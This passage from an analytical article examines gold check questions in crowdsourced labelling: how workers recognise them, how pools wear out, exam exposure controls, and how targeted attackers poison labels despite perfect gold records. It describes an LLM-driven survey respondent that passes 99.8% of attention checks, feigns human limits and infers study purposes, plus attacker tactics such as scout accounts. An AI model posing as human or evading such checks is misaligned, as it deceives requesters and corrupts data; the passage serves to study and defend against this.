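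The researchers chose gold reviews that were harder than average. Workers could find out whether the marks were right only by missing a gold item and getting the platform's correction, which would never have happened if the gold reviews had been very easy.

People in the second group seem to have spent about three pages testing the marks. After that, they gave more time to the marked reviews and less to the others, and took about as long per page as the control group. Their accuracy on the unmarked reviews did not fall. Over the whole job it was 89%, against 66% in the control group, but the difference was not statistically significant. Without the first three pages, it was 92% against 64%, a difference that was significant at the 5% level on a one-sided test.

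This gain is suspiciously large. Workers in a pilot run without any marks got about 90% of these ordinary reviews right, so the control group may just have done badly. It is safer to conclude only that knowing where the gold was did not make people careless on the ordinary reviews. The group with unreliable marks was indistinguishable from the control group in time and accuracy, which suggests that workers ignored a tool they couldn't trust.

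Checco and colleagues suggest that workers did well because they no longer had to worry about a hidden test. This is plausible, because good workers do sometimes fail gold items and lose their pay, which gives them an honest reason to want to know where the tests are. The careful workers in this experiment also spent extra time on gold items, so extra time is poor evidence of cheating.

The experiment is weaker evidence about people who would seek out such a tool themselves, because the requester supplied it and explained it in the instructions. Workers might reasonably have guessed that the requester would look at their other answers too. The researchers did not test whether workers would adopt the tool on their own. The live job also provides no evidence about a targeted attacker, who would use the marks to avoid the gold items inside the target set.

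### Language models

A worker with a language model can pass a check without recognising it, and many online workers already have access to one. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, cites a 2024 sample from Prolific, a site that recruits people for paid studies, in which 34.3% of respondents said they had used AI to answer open-ended questions. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* reports that 45% of participants in a Prolific study copied or pasted on a page with an open-ended question, though some of them may not have used a chatbot.

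Westwood built an automated respondent that completes whole surveys. It ran on o4-mini, an OpenAI model from 2025, and took on a new persona for each run. Westwood gave it 20 attention checks from the research literature, 300 times each. The checks covered following instructions, reading comprehension and simple reasoning. The respondent made 10 errors in 6,000 trials, a pass rate of 99.8%. According to 404 Media's *A Researcher Made an AI That Completely Breaks the Online Surveys*, a completed survey cost about five cents to generate, while people typically earn $1.50 for one.

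These checks work on people because attention is tiring, so people ration it. *How online studies must increase their defences against AI* says researchers designed such safeguards for inattention and misunderstanding, not for respondents who adapt. A program gives every question the same attention, so it doesn't need to work out which ones matter.

The effect of AI models on gold checks depends on the job. If the shop's gold reviews resemble its real ones, a model that does well on the gold will probably do well on the rest, and the shop gets decent labels from a source it didn't intend to pay. The damage is greater where the requester wants something that no answer key can test. Tchernichovski and Jacoby (2026), in *From authenticity ecosystems to human–AI hybrid societies*, give the example of a survey about shampoo, which an AI agent can answer fluently without ever having used any. They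 think the people who deploy such agents are trying to earn a few dollars and mean no harm, so their motive is close to that of workers who spot gold items.

Some evidence also suggests that models can infer a question's purpose. Westwood included trap questions that are easy for a model and nearly impossible for most people, such as reciting the US Constitution exactly. The automated respondent, whose general instructions told it to imitate human limitations, declined 97.7% of them. In a well-known political science experiment, it correctly guessed the study's purpose 85% of the time in one version and 96% in the other. Nobody in this work tested whether a model can pick out gold items in a labelling job, but spotting an item that is too clean or too obvious looks like the same kind of task.

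How often this happens is disputed, and the figures come from surveys rather than labelling. In *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) tried 12 detection tests on commercial AI agents and on people they had watched take a survey in person, then kept the five that best separated the two groups. Of the people watched in person, 2.4% failed at least one of the five. Across seven online platforms, the share ranged from 6% on Prolific to 41% on a service that draws on Mechanical Turk.

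Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports much lower numbers from a study that Prolific paid for. The study flagged under 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, and about 16% of 400 from Mechanical Turk. The researchers blamed old-fashioned scripted bots, because the flagged answers were poor and chatbots that took the same survey outperformed humans on nearly every measure. Westwood objected that Prolific had a financial stake in the result and had not let outsiders examine its detection tool. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), two of whom disclosed ties to Prolific, argue that Westwood overstates the danger. Mechanical Turk is far worse than the others in both sets of figures.

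The most effective test that Zhang and colleagues found had no answer key and was based on how the respondent typed, including speed, rhythm and pasting. None of the agents that outside experts built without knowing the tests got past all five. Another expert, who knew every test and could practise on the survey, built an agent that was never detected by the four tests it faced. That agent took 22.5 minutes per survey, against 8.2 for a person, and cost $6.23 to run for a payment of $1, so using it would have lost money. Zhang and colleagues conclude that knowing the specific tests matters most, and advise researchers to keep changing them.

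## How often must gold items be replaced?

Requesters can't stop workers from pooling what they have seen, but they can make the pooled counts useless by showing each gold item no more often than a real one. If every real item gets r answers, any item that a group of workers counts more than r times must be gold. The requester should therefore replace each gold item after r showings, so a job that collects G gold answers in total needs about G/r gold items.

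### What the shop would need

The shop wants three answers to each of 2,000 reviews, or 6,000 real answers. Suppose each worker takes the quiz of ten gold reviews and then does a single page, which has nine real reviews and one gold one. Each worker then gives nine real answers and 11 gold ones. The shop needs 667 workers, who together give about 7,300 gold answers. With 100 gold reviews, each one appears about 73 times. If the shop retires a gold review after three showings, it needs more than 2,400 of them, which is more than the 2,000 reviews it wants labelled.

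| Pages per worker | Workers | Gold answers | Showings per item, with 100 gold items | Gold items needed at three showings each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 667 | 7,333 | 73 | 2,444 |
| 3 | 222 | 2,889 | 29 | 963 |
| 9 | 74 | 1,407 | 14 | 469 |
| 90 | 7 | 741 | 7 | 247 |

One person can do at most 90 pages with 100 gold reviews, and even then each gold review appears more than twice as often as a real one. If the shop keeps 100 gold reviews in use at a time, it has to replace all of them after about 27 workers who do one page each, or after 16 who do nine pages each.

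Collecting more answers per review doesn't help, because r cancels out. Ten answers per review would let each gold review appear ten times, but the shop would also need more than three times as many workers and quizzes. Gold items blend in when they are as large a share of the distinct questions as of the questions each worker sees. A worker who does three pages sees 13 gold items among 40, or 32.5%, and 963 gold reviews are 32.5% of the 2,963 distinct reviews in that job.

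Most of the demand for gold items comes from the quiz, which accounts for 91% of the gold answers when workers do one page each and 53% when they do nine. Candidates who fail the quiz add to the demand, because each uses ten gold showings without labeling anything. If one candidate in five fails, the shop needs 3,000 gold reviews at one page per worker and 531 at nine.

The shop could avoid much of this by keeping a separate set of gold reviews for the quiz and never putting them on the work pages. Workers already know that everything in the quiz is gold, so those reviews don't need to stay hidden. The quiz answers would leak, and some people would pass with answers from friends, but the hidden gold on the work pages would still test them afterwards. Those pages use one gold answer for every nine real ones, or 667 gold answers, which requires 222 gold reviews no matter how long workers stay.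 That is still more than twice the size of the shop's pool, and well above the few tens to a hundred that Liu and colleagues recommend.

Workers can still spot a gold review when its number of showings is limited. If the platform collects all three answers to a real review within an hour, a gold review that comes back two days later stands out on its second showing. Feedback also reveals gold early. If workers miss 10% of gold items, there is about a 27% chance that, by the end of a gold review's third showing, at least one worker will have missed it and seen the correction. Retirement limits the harm, since a revealed review has at most two showings left.

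### How quickly a fixed pool wears out

Checco and colleagues modelled a job with the same settings as the shop's, in which all the workers report what they see. They treat a gold item as recognised once workers have reported it more often than any real item can appear, which here means four times. They call this standard cautious because someone comparing the counts can suspect that an item is gold before being certain.

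They calculate that the chance of recognising a gold item passes 99.9% after 50 workers, even if each does only one page. That looks too high for the standard they describe. After 50 workers, the quizzes alone give a chance of about three-quarters, and the one gold item on each worker's page raises it to about 81%. Reaching 99% takes about 90 workers. The difference matters little to the shop, because the job needs 667 workers at one page each, and on either figure the gold pool is useless after the first seventh of the work.

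A larger pool lasts longer. In the same model, if each worker answers 30 questions, real and gold combined, after the quiz and there is more than one gold item for every six or so real ones (over 16%), the chance of recognition is still below 20% when a quarter of the work is done. A direct calculation with 320 gold reviews gives about 19%. The chance then rises to about two in three by the halfway point and about 98% by the end, when each gold review has appeared nine times on average. Doubling or tripling the pool and then leaving it unchanged therefore protects only the early part of the job.

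Even a requester who supplies many gold items can have too few. In the log of the political-text job, roughly 335 gold items received nearly 6,000 of the judgements, or about 18 each, while each real question received ten. Limiting each gold item to ten showings would have required almost 600 of them.

### Countermeasures

The simplest idea is to show the gold items more evenly. Checco and colleagues reran their simulation on that log with a platform that always served the gold item shown least so far, instead of drawing at random. Accuracy changed by less than 2.5% and the time spent by a few seconds, and neither difference was statistically significant. They think random drawing from a small pool is already so even that little is left to gain.

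Serving the least-seen item first evens out the showings but doesn't lower their average, so it helps only if the pool is large enough. If the shop had its 963 gold reviews and drew them at random, about 35% would still appear four times or more. To prevent this, the platform has to count each review's showings and stop at three.

Buying more answers per real item helps only a little, which is consistent with r cancelling. In the simulations it slowed the attack, mostly early in the job, and Checco and colleagues judged the effect too limited for the price. Writing more gold works better but costs more, and the shop would need a bigger increase than the one that they estimated would add 54% to the cost of the political-text job. Gold now makes up 4.8% of the shop's distinct reviews, and would have to make up 19% if workers did nine pages each and 33% if they did three.

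They are most hopeful about keeping workers longer, through better task design or rewards. The shop then needs fewer workers and gives fewer quizzes, and people who stay get better at the job. Going from one page per worker to nine cuts the shop's need for gold by four-fifths. But a worker who does 90 pages labels 810 of the 2,000 reviews, so a dishonest one can affect far more of the data than someone who leaves after a page.

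Other countermeasures interfere with the counting. The shared tool that Checco and colleagues designed sends a central server a short fingerprint of each question instead of its text, and the server counts the fingerprints. A platform could turn all its text into images and make the underlying page code look the same for every question, so that workers could learn nothing from the fingerprints, but this would require rebuilding much of the platform. Checco and colleagues also suggest serving a few gold items very often, to confuse a program that expects the counts to fall into two groups, but they have not tested this.

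### Cheaper gold

If gold has to be replaced every twenty workers or so, whether replacement is practical depends on the price of each new item. In 2011, Oleson and colleagues proposed programmatic gold, in which a person writes or checks a few seed questions and software produces many more from them with known answers. Checco and colleagues agree that this makes gold cheaper and easier to scale.

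Checco and colleagues also designed their tool to defeat generated gold. Its fingerprints come from simhash, which gives similar texts similar fingerprints, and the server groups near matches. Arithmetic puzzles that differ only in their numbers end up in one group, as do captchas. So if the shop generated 963 gold reviews by changing the brand and colour in 100 originals, workers might still see 100 groups with about 29 showings each. Checco and colleagues say that generated gold would be ideal if each item were different enough to get a distant fingerprint, but that designing it would be costly.

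Language models have since made it much easier to write items that differ in more than a few words. The *Duolingo English Test* technical manual (Duolingo, 2025) describes how this works for an online English exam. Once experts have settled the design and the prompt, Duolingo can quickly generate hundreds or thousands of questions. Automatic filters remove obvious faults, subject experts edit the questions, and two or three other reviewers check each one for fairness. The pool is so large that any two sittings are unlikely to share a question.

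The shop could do the same by asking a model for a review in which the customer complains about tight sleeves, so that the answer is known in advance. Staff would then read each review instead of writing it. The difficulty is that a gold review has to pass for one that a customer typed on a phone, whereas an exam question can look manufactured because candidates know that it is a test. Workers who learn to spot machine-written reviews could identify the gold items without any counts.

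Real items can also become gold. If three honest workers who are each 90% accurate label every review independently, all three will be right on about 1,460 of the 2,000, and they will all give the same wrong answer on fewer than one review on average. The shop could then use the reviews with unanimous answers as gold.

However, these reviews have already been shown three times, so a fourth showing in the same job would identify them as gold. Promoted items are therefore more useful in the shop's next batch of reviews, where the counts start again from zero unless workers have kept their earlier counts. Choosing reviews by unanimous agreement also favors easy ones, and workers who all misread the same instruction will agree on the same mistake.

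Promotion also lets an attacker influence the answer key. Suppose a targeted attacker holds a fifth of the accounts and marks every review of one brand "neither". The attacker has a 0.8% chance of supplying all three answers for any given review of that brand, but about a 10% chance of supplying at least two, which is enough if the shop accepts two out of three. A wrong answer in the gold pool then counts against honest workers who answer correctly and in favour of the attacker's accounts.

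An attacker can keep reviews out of the pool more easily than they can put false ones in. If a brand review mentions a size or fit problem, a single "neither" from the attacker prevents unanimity. An attacker with a fifth of the accounts would do this to about half of these reviews, and the promoted gold would then contain few of the items that could catch them. An expert could pick some of the disputed reviews and settle them, which costs more per item but stops the attacker from controlling what becomes gold.

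### How exams limit reuse

Exam boards ran into the same problem when computers let candidates sit a test on almost any day, because the boards could no longer write a new paper for each sitting. The Los Angeles Times article *Electronic Grad School Test Challenged* (1994) reports that the test-preparation company Kaplan sent 20 employees to take the computerised Graduate Record Examination (GRE), an American test for admission to graduate school. Each took it once and memorised what they could, and together they collected 70% to 80% of the questions. If they remembered everything and the questions were drawn at random, that result implies that each sitting used about one-fifteenth of the pool. The shop's quiz uses a tenth of its pool, so 20 workers who compared quizzes would know about 88 of the 100 gold reviews.

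The Educational Testing Service, which runs the exam, briefly suspended the computer version and promised to show each question to a smaller share of candidates. Eight years later, a much larger leak occurred. The Dartmouth's *Cheating scandal rocks GRE, ETS* (2002) reports that students in China, South Korea and Taiwan had posted memorised questions online. Average verbal scores rose by 100 points in China and 50 in South Korea, on a scale from 200 to 800. The testing service replaced the computer exam in those places with a paper one, offered twice in the following year.

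Testing specialists measure reuse by the exposure rate, the number of times a question appears divided by the number of tests given. *A Review of Item Exposure Control Strategies for Computerized Adaptive Testing* (Georgiadou, Triantafillou and Economides, 2007) covers the main ways of limiting it. Adaptive tests choose each question to suit the candidate's estimated ability, so they tend to pick the same few informative questions. One remedy is to choose at random among several of the best questions. Another, the Sympson-Hetter method, shows a selected question only with a certain probability. Test designers use simulations to set this probability low for questions the computer selects often and close to 1 for those it rarely selects. A labelling platform that draws its gold questions at random doesn't favor particular questions, so it needs a bigger pool more than this kind of control.

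Von Davier, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Analytics for Quality Assurance for Item Pools (AQuAP)*, describe how Duolingo tracks the size of its question pool. Dividing the number of questions in the pool by the number each sitting uses gives the number of complete sittings before any question has to repeat. They recommend at least 20 for high-stakes exams and call anything below 10 constrained. The figure for the shop's 100 gold reviews is about 9 if workers do one page and about 5 if they do nine. Uneven use lowers the true figure. In their example, a pool nominally good for 40 sittings is good for only 10 when a few questions account for most of the use.

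Getting to 20 showings would take the shop 220 to 380 gold reviews, compared with the 469 to 2,444 it needs to keep gold at three. Exams can repeat questions more often because they don't have to hide them among real items. A leaked exam question helps only candidates who learn the answer in advance, but a worker can exploit a gold question just by recognising it as a check. A common rule for exams is to show no question to more than 20% of candidates. The shop's gold already meets that standard, since each review goes to between 11% and 19% of workers, but workers can still recognise it easily.

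Exams also offer a way to add new items continuously. *S2A3* (Sharpnack, Tsigler and colleagues, 2026) describes an exam in which new questions go straight into the live test without a separate trial. Software predicts each question's difficulty from its features, and a question counts for less in the score while that prediction is uncertain. In 100,000 simulated sittings, the most-used question appeared in just over 1%, with no loss of score accuracy. A requester could treat new gold this way, giving a promoted or machine-written item little weight in a worker's record until an expert has confirmed its answer. The exposure figure doesn't carry over, because it still means more than a thousand showings of one question.

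Yi, Zhang and Chang (2006), in *Severity of Organized Item Theft in Computerized Adaptive Testing*, found that organised theft of exam questions could be very severe, especially when the thieves took the test soon after a question pool came into use. A shop that releases all its gold at the start gives thieves the same opportunity. If it instead releases the gold in batches of 100 and retires each batch after about 23 workers, someone who copies the gold on the first day learns only questions that will soon be retired. In exams, splitting a pool does not always improve security, and Zhang and Chang (2005), in *The Effectiveness of Enhancing Test Security by Using Multiple Item Pools*, work out the conditions under which several pools protect better than one.

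Some exam researchers retire a question when the answers show that it has leaked, instead of after a set number of showings. Chen, Lee and Li (2020), in *Item Quality Control in Educational Testing*, estimate the probability that each question's behaviour has changed. They then flag as few questions as possible while keeping the expected share of changed questions among the rest below a limit such as 1%, and test developers review the flagged ones. Flagging too many creates unnecessary work writing replacements, while flagging too few leaves leaked questions in use. Chen, Lee and Li warn against relying on the percentage of correct answers, because it also rises when a stronger group of candidates sits the exam. Accuracy on gold items can likewise rise without a leak, because excluding weak workers raises it on every item.

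This method suits exams better than labelling. A worker who recognizes a gold review but doesn't know its answer still has to work it out, so accuracy on that review doesn't change. Even if workers also shared the answers, and accuracy on a leaked review rose from 90% to 98%, the shop would need about 58 more answers to detect the change at the usual error rates, whereas the exposure rule calls for retiring the review after three answers.

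## What does a perfect gold record prove about the items an attacker has chosen?

Suppose the shop has solved all the problems described so far. Its gold reviews look like ordinary ones, it retires each after three showings, and workers cannot recognise them. A targeted attacker can still finish the job with a perfect gold record.

The attacker who marks every review of one shoe brand "neither" still answers reviews of other brands as well as they can, as an honest worker would. If the gold pool contains no review of the targeted brand, an attacker and an honest worker of equal skill are equally likely to produce any given set of gold answers, including sets with mistakes, so the shop can't use those answers to tell them apart.

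### Why the odds stay the same

Bayes' rule gives the effect of a gold record on the odds that a worker is an attacker:

odds after = odds before × P(record if attacker) / P(record if honest)

Suppose one in 50 workers is a targeted attacker. A worker answers 30 gold reviews, none of them about the targeted brand, and gets them all right. If attackers and honest workers are both 95% accurate when they try, each has a chance of 0.95^30, or about 21%, of doing this. The likelihood ratio, which is the attacker's chance divided by the honest worker's, is therefore 1. The odds that this worker is an attacker stay at 1 to 49, a probability of 2%.

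More gold questions of the same kind make no difference. An honest worker and an attacker each have only about one chance in five million of getting 300 out of 300 right, so the probability that the worker is an attacker is still 2%.

The same record is strong evidence that a worker isn't corrupting a tenth of all items at random. A worker who did so would be only 4% as likely as an honest one to get 30 out of 30, so a perfect score would cut the probability of this kind of corruption from 2% to below 0.1%.

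If attackers are more skilled than honest workers, a perfect record even makes a worker more likely to be an attacker. Suppose attackers are 99% accurate when they try and honest workers are 90% accurate. Attackers then answer all 30 gold questions correctly about 74% of the time, and honest workers about 4% of the time, so a perfect record raises the probability that a worker is an attacker from 2% to 26%. The real increase would be much smaller, because honest workers vary in accuracy and the best of them also have perfect records.

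### The chance of a gold item in the target set

Usually a few gold items do fall inside the target set, and the attacker gets those wrong. Let c be the coverage, the share of gold items inside the target set, and g the number of gold answers the worker gives. If everyone answers all other gold correctly, the chance that the attacker makes at least one gold error is

1 − (1 − c)^g

This is the formula for a worker who corrupts items at random, with coverage in place of the corrupted share.

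| Coverage | 20 gold answers | 100 gold answers | 300 gold answers | Gold answers needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | no number is enough |
| 0.1% | 2% | 10% | 26% | 2,995 |
| 0.5% | 10% | 39% | 78% | 598 |
| 2% | 33% | 87% | over 99% | 149 |

These figures are optimistic, because they treat a single wrong answer as proof, although honest workers make mistakes too.

They also assume that the shop draws new gold for every answer. With a fixed pool, the target set may contain no gold. Suppose the attacker targets a small brand with ten of the 2,000 reviews (0.5%). If the shop draws 100 gold reviews at random from the same stock, the chance that none is about that brand is 61%. In that case the attacker is safe under any number of accounts until the shop changes the pool.

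Gold questions inside the target set, by contrast, expose an attacker quickly. An honest worker who is 90% accurate gets a given gold review of the brand wrong one time in ten, while the attacker always does, so each wrong answer multiplies the odds that the worker is an attacker by ten. Three wrong answers out of three raise those odds from 1:49 to about 20:1, a probability of 95%. The shop will see this only if it scores the brand separately, because the same three errors among 100 gold answers give an overall score of 97%.

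Whoever chooses the gold reviews would also have to guess which reviews the attacker is targeting. Covering 50 brands with three gold reviews each would take 150 reviews, more than the whole pool. The target could also be defined by something other than brand, such as reviews that mention wide feet or those from the week after a change of factory.

### Why gold rarely covers the items worth attacking

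Requesters choose gold questions that have clear answers. Appen advises making test questions easy enough for anyone who follows the instructions, and it lets requesters disable any that turn out to be too ambiguous for a fair test. This protects honest workers, but it takes contested items out of the gold pool.

Liu and colleagues propose an automatic method for language-model data that deliberately chooses clear-cut items as gold. A reward model predicts which of two chatbot answers people will prefer, and the requester takes the items with the most certain predictions. Experts can then filter the list further. This is a sound way to choose gold, since a question on which people split evenly can't separate a thoughtful answer from a random one, but it means contested items never become gold. *Users as Annotators* (2025) notes that preference data often has no true answer, so for some contested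 items no gold could exist.

One false answer also does the most damage on contested items. Suppose a review says that the shoes pinched for a week and then felt fine, and 60% of honest workers call this a fit problem while 40% say "neither". With three honest answers, "fit problem" wins 65% of the time. If the attacker supplies one of the three, that falls to 36%, a drop of 29 points. On a clear complaint that 90% of honest workers label correctly, one false answer lowers the chance of a correct label from 97% to 81%, a drop of 16 points.

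The false answer, "neither", is also less suspicious on the contested review, where 40% of honest workers give it. Each such answer multiplies the odds of an attack by only 2.5 there, compared with ten on the clear complaint. Three of them raise the odds about 16-fold instead of 1,000-fold.

Honest people disagree a lot on some kinds of question. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) studied human ratings used to train language models. When they removed the least consistent raters, the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. An attacker who gave a few slanted verdicts would be hard to find among answers that vary this much.

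Requesters can write gold questions for subjective items by accepting several answers. In Appen's example, a test question about the mood of a tweet accepts both "Slightly Positive" and "Highly Positive". That is fair to workers, but someone who wants a company to look less popular can always pick the less positive accepted answer and never miss a test question.

Coverage is even lower for rare items. The 40 reviews of one brand are only 2% of the job, but if the shop's manager looks at the totals for each brand, those reviews determine what the manager concludes about that brand. Gold questions also tend to be older than the work, so a pool written in spring contains nothing about a shoe that goes on sale in autumn.

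### Competence and good faith

A good gold record shows that the worker understands the instructions, can label items like the gold ones, and took care over the gold items. For most workers, it is also a good guide to the rest of their answers. Liu and colleagues had 90 people choose between pairs of chatbot answers. Those who got every gold question right were more accurate on ordinary questions than those who missed at least one. The difference was larger for gold questions that resembled ordinary ones than for questions that simply told people which option to pick.

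Inferring a worker's accuracy on other items from their gold record requires assuming that their effort doesn't depend on the item. In one version of the model that Liu and colleagues use, a worker either tries or guesses at random, and the chance of trying is the same for every item. A bored worker may fit this model reasonably well. A targeted attacker has to read each review to find out whether it belongs to the target set and which answer to avoid, so they try on every item but still don't fit the model.

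Platforms tend to blur the difference between being able to label well and intending to. In its advice on evaluating chatbots, Appen says that workers who consistently choose the correct answer on a golden set "will demonstrate their trustworthiness". Jagabathula, Subramanian and Venkataraman (2017) more carefully describe gold questions as a way to identify workers with low reliability, and attribute bad labels to both unintentional and intentional errors.

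Attackers tried to exploit this gap in reCAPTCHA, a service that asked website visitors to prove they were human by typing two distorted words. The service already had the answer for one, the control word, which worked as a gold item. The other was a real item, a word from a scanned book or newspaper that software had failed to read. Von Ahn, Maurer and colleagues explain in *reCAPTCHA* that if the visitor types the control word correctly, the system "gains confidence" that the other word is also right. This worked very well with honest visitors, and the system correctly transcribed 99.1% of a sample of 24,080 words from old newspapers.

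In 2009, Time magazine added reCAPTCHA to its poll of influential people while members of the online group Anonymous were rigging the vote. According to Music Machinery's *moot wins, Time Inc. loses* (2009), they tried to poison the service by typing the easy word correctly and entering the same obscene word for the hard one. If they did this often enough, reCAPTCHA would accept the obscene word as the answer for many scanned words, and their voting software could get through again.

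von Ahn and colleagues had already considered this kind of poisoning and called it infeasible. An unknown word could become a control word only after three people had typed it identically, each after getting a different control word right, and an attacker who guessed those three control words would succeed once in 10^15 tries. That calculation applies to a program that can't read. A person who can read gets the control words right almost every time, so the known answers are no obstacle.

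The plan failed because other visitors gave far more answers than the group did. Von Ahn and Maurer, in replies published by Music Machinery, said that the service sent each word to several random users and handled more than 400 million challenges a week. The group completed about 200,000 in all. Even if they had done so within a single week and typed the false word every time, they would have supplied about one answer in 2,000. A false word needed three votes, and the chance that the group gave the first three answers to a given word would have been about one in eight billion.

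The shop has no such crowd. If its workers all stay for 90 pages, about seven people do the entire job, and an attacker with three of the seven accounts would supply at least two of the three answers for about a third of the brand's reviews.

### How a good record helps the attacker

Appen weights each worker's vote by a trust score, so a worker with a perfect record votes with weight 1. Suppose one honest worker with a score of 0.9 reports a fit problem, another with 0.8 reports a size problem, and the attacker says "neither". A plain majority vote would be a three-way tie. With trust scores, "neither" wins with a confidence of 1/2.7, or 0.37.

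Two honest workers who agree still outvote the attacker under this rule, because any two workers above the 70% threshold have a combined weight of at least 1.4. Other methods give good records more influence. The widely used Dawid–Skene model estimates each worker's accuracy from how well their answers fit with everyone else's, then combines the answers by multiplying probabilities. Suppose an item has two answers that are equally likely at the start. Two honest workers who are each 85% accurate choose one, and the attacker, whose estimated accuracy is 98%, chooses the other. The relative weights are 0.98 × 0.15² = 0.0221 for the attacker's answer and 0.02 × 0.85² = 0.0145 for the honest one, so the attacker's answer has a 60% probability under the model and wins. A worker in the shop's job who labels everything correctly except the 40 targeted reviews has an accuracy of 98%.

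Miao, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Attack under Disguise*, tested how far malicious workers can exploit the Dawid–Skene model. They took three sets of real labels from Mechanical Turk and added simulated malicious workers, who agreed with honest workers on items they were unlikely to overturn and gave false labels where the result was vulnerable. When 5% of workers were malicious, the model rated them as highly reliable compared with the honest ones. Simulated workers who always contradicted the honest answer got very low ratings, and those who answered at random got about 0.5.

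The attack did the most damage on a set of 2,134 photographs, where workers judged whether a smile showed real enjoyment. When 27% of workers were malicious, it changed nearly half of the final labels, while the two cruder strategies had little effect. Two malicious workers changed more than 10% of the results, or over 213 photographs, by adding 250 false or disguising labels each to a dataset that already had 17,729. On 1,000 tweets with 20 honest labels each, the attack never changed more than about 2% of the results. The number of labels per item probably explains part of this difference, but the smile photographs had about eight labels each and still suffered more than a product-matching dataset with three. Smiles may also be harder to judge, with more photographs on which honest workers were nearly split.

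The experiment is limited evidence about gold. It included no gold items, and in the main tests the attacker could see every honest worker's labels, which few real attackers could do. When the attacker knew the honest labels for only 30% of the items, the attack still worked, though less well, and the malicious workers kept their high ratings. Miao and colleagues also count every changed label as a success, but Tahmasebian, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Crowdsourcing Under Data Poisoning Attacks*, object that some of those changes may have corrected labels that were wrong before the attack.

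Tahmasebian and colleagues measured accuracy against the true answers instead, and one of their attacks needs no knowledge of anyone else's labels. Their malicious workers gave false answers on a chosen set of items, 20% of a product-matching dataset and 10% of a tweet dataset, and answered the rest truthfully. As the researchers added more of these workers, overall accuracy rose because most of the workers' answers were correct, but accuracy on the targeted items fell. A requester who checked only overall accuracy would think the new workers had improved the data.

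Dawid–Skene was one of the best methods against workers who gave false answers everywhere, but one of the most vulnerable to targeted attacks, because it overestimated the reliability of attackers who answered other items truthfully. Fang, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Data Poisoning Attacks and Defenses to Crowdsourcing Systems*, attribute this weakness to an assumption behind most such methods, that all workers are benign and their errors random.

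Tahmasebian and colleagues found that Dawid–Skene and a related method recovered some accuracy when the target set became large enough, because by then the attackers gave so many false answers that their ratings fell. Collecting more answers per item also made the attacks less effective.

### If gold is a random sample of the work

Defenders of gold can reply that hidden gold makes every false answer risky, because an attacker who can't recognise gold never knows whether a targeted review is a check. This holds for contested and rare reviews too, as long as the shop draws its gold at random from the real stream of reviews.

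Under that condition the reply is largely correct. Coverage then equals the target set's share of the work, and the attacker can't reduce the risk of each false answer by choosing different items. At a gold share of 10%, an attacker corrupts nine real items on average before the first gold error, the same as a worker who corrupts at random. In the shop's job, an attacker who does 90 pages gives false answers on about 16 real reviews of the brand and has an 84% chance of meeting at least one gold review of it.

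But the shop also has to react to that one error. With a 70% threshold, an attacker who misses two of 100 gold reviews scores 98% and keeps the job, any bonus, and nearly full weight in aggregation. To act on single errors, someone has to check each one, and an honest worker who is 90% accurate makes ten for every 100 gold answers.

Drawing gold questions at random also takes more expert time, because experts have to settle whatever comes up, including the review about shoes that pinched for a week. If the shop punishes workers for disagreeing with the expert, it unfairly punishes 40% of honest workers on that item. Random drawing therefore works best for jobs with objective answers and few honest errors, such as transcribing printed serial numbers. It also requires accounts to be hard to replace, because five accounts that each leave nine false answers can together corrupt all of the brand's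 reviews.

### If the attacker can't tell which items are safe

A cautious attacker who is unsure which questions are gold might give up. How much this uncertainty deters an attacker depends on what they would lose by missing one. A vetted contractor with one account, a good income and a signed contract has a lot to lose from a single unexplained error, while an anonymous worker on a platform with a 70% threshold loses almost nothing.

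Attackers can also find out which items are safe to corrupt. Platforms publish their advice on choosing gold, so anyone can work out that ambiguous items are unlikely to be checks. Feedback can reveal the checks themselves. An attacker could use one account to mark every review of the brand "neither", and the platform would show the correct answer whenever that account missed a gold review. After 90 pages, the account would have seen all 100 gold reviews and still have a score of 98%, and the attacker would know which two concern the brand. The attacker's other accounts could then answer those two correctly and corrupt the other reviews of the brand, which would reduce the effective coverage from 2% to zero.

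The shop can prevent this by hiding the corrections, or by retiring gold after a few showings so that the scout's information is soon out of date. An attacker who works alone with one account can't use a scout. In these cases, the attacker's uncertainty about which items are gold does protect the target set, but only the part that the gold covers.

### If most bad workers are lazy

Another reply is that targeted attackers are rare, and gold is meant for the careless and dishonest workers requesters meet every day. Evidence from ordinary jobs supports this. For *Brexit Means Brexit* (2026), Mechanical Turk workers labeled the stance of Reddit posts. Agreement in the first two batches was 0.746 and 0.710, well below the expected 0.80. Several prolific workers turned out not to have read the posts and were labeling at random or by a fixed rule. The paper calls these workers malicious, but its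 description fits people trying to do as much paid work as possible with as little effort as possible.

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), which collected preferences about chatbot answers, removed more than 350 annotators who had failed several checks. Its examples of "active adversarial behavior" are copying and pasting feedback and apparently using AI to write it. The typical offender in the survey by Gadiraju and colleagues also pasted text to finish faster.

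A requester with a dull, uncontroversial job can reasonably spend its checking budget on catching lazy workers. If one worker in 1,000 is a targeted attacker, a job with 74 workers has about a 7% chance of including one. The requester might accept that risk, but it would be relying on its estimate of how common attackers are, and its gold results are no reason to lower that estimate.

Counts of bad workers don't help much in estimating how many workers are attackers, because the checks behind those counts detect carelessness. The Brexit project removed anyone who agreed with the majority of the other annotators on less than a quarter of the posts. An attacker who answers honestly on 98% of items would agree with the majority nearly as often as the best workers do. Removing careless workers also raises the proportion of attackers among those who remain. If 1,000 applicants include 300 careless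 workers and ten attackers, and gold questions remove only the careless workers, the attackers' share rises from 1% to about 1.4%.

How rare attackers are depends on what they can gain. Fang and colleagues give the examples of a company that sabotages a competitor's system and somebody who feeds false reports to a navigation service to misdirect drivers. Hostility may be normal where participants compete with each other. *Researchers find malicious behavior the norm in crowdsourcing contests* (Yirka, 2014) reports on a study that reached this conclusion by applying game theory to data from such contests, though contest entrants have a reason to hurt each other that workers on fixed pay don't. Attackers aren't always motivated by money. The people who rigged the Time poll did it to make the first letters of the top 21 names spell out a joke, and some spent more than 40 hours voting by hand.

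## How do gold checks work when the labels are preferences or written answers?

Most of the shop's reviews have a right answer that an expert can write down in advance. The labels that train chatbots often have no such answer, so gold items for them are much harder to write.

### Comparisons and demonstrations

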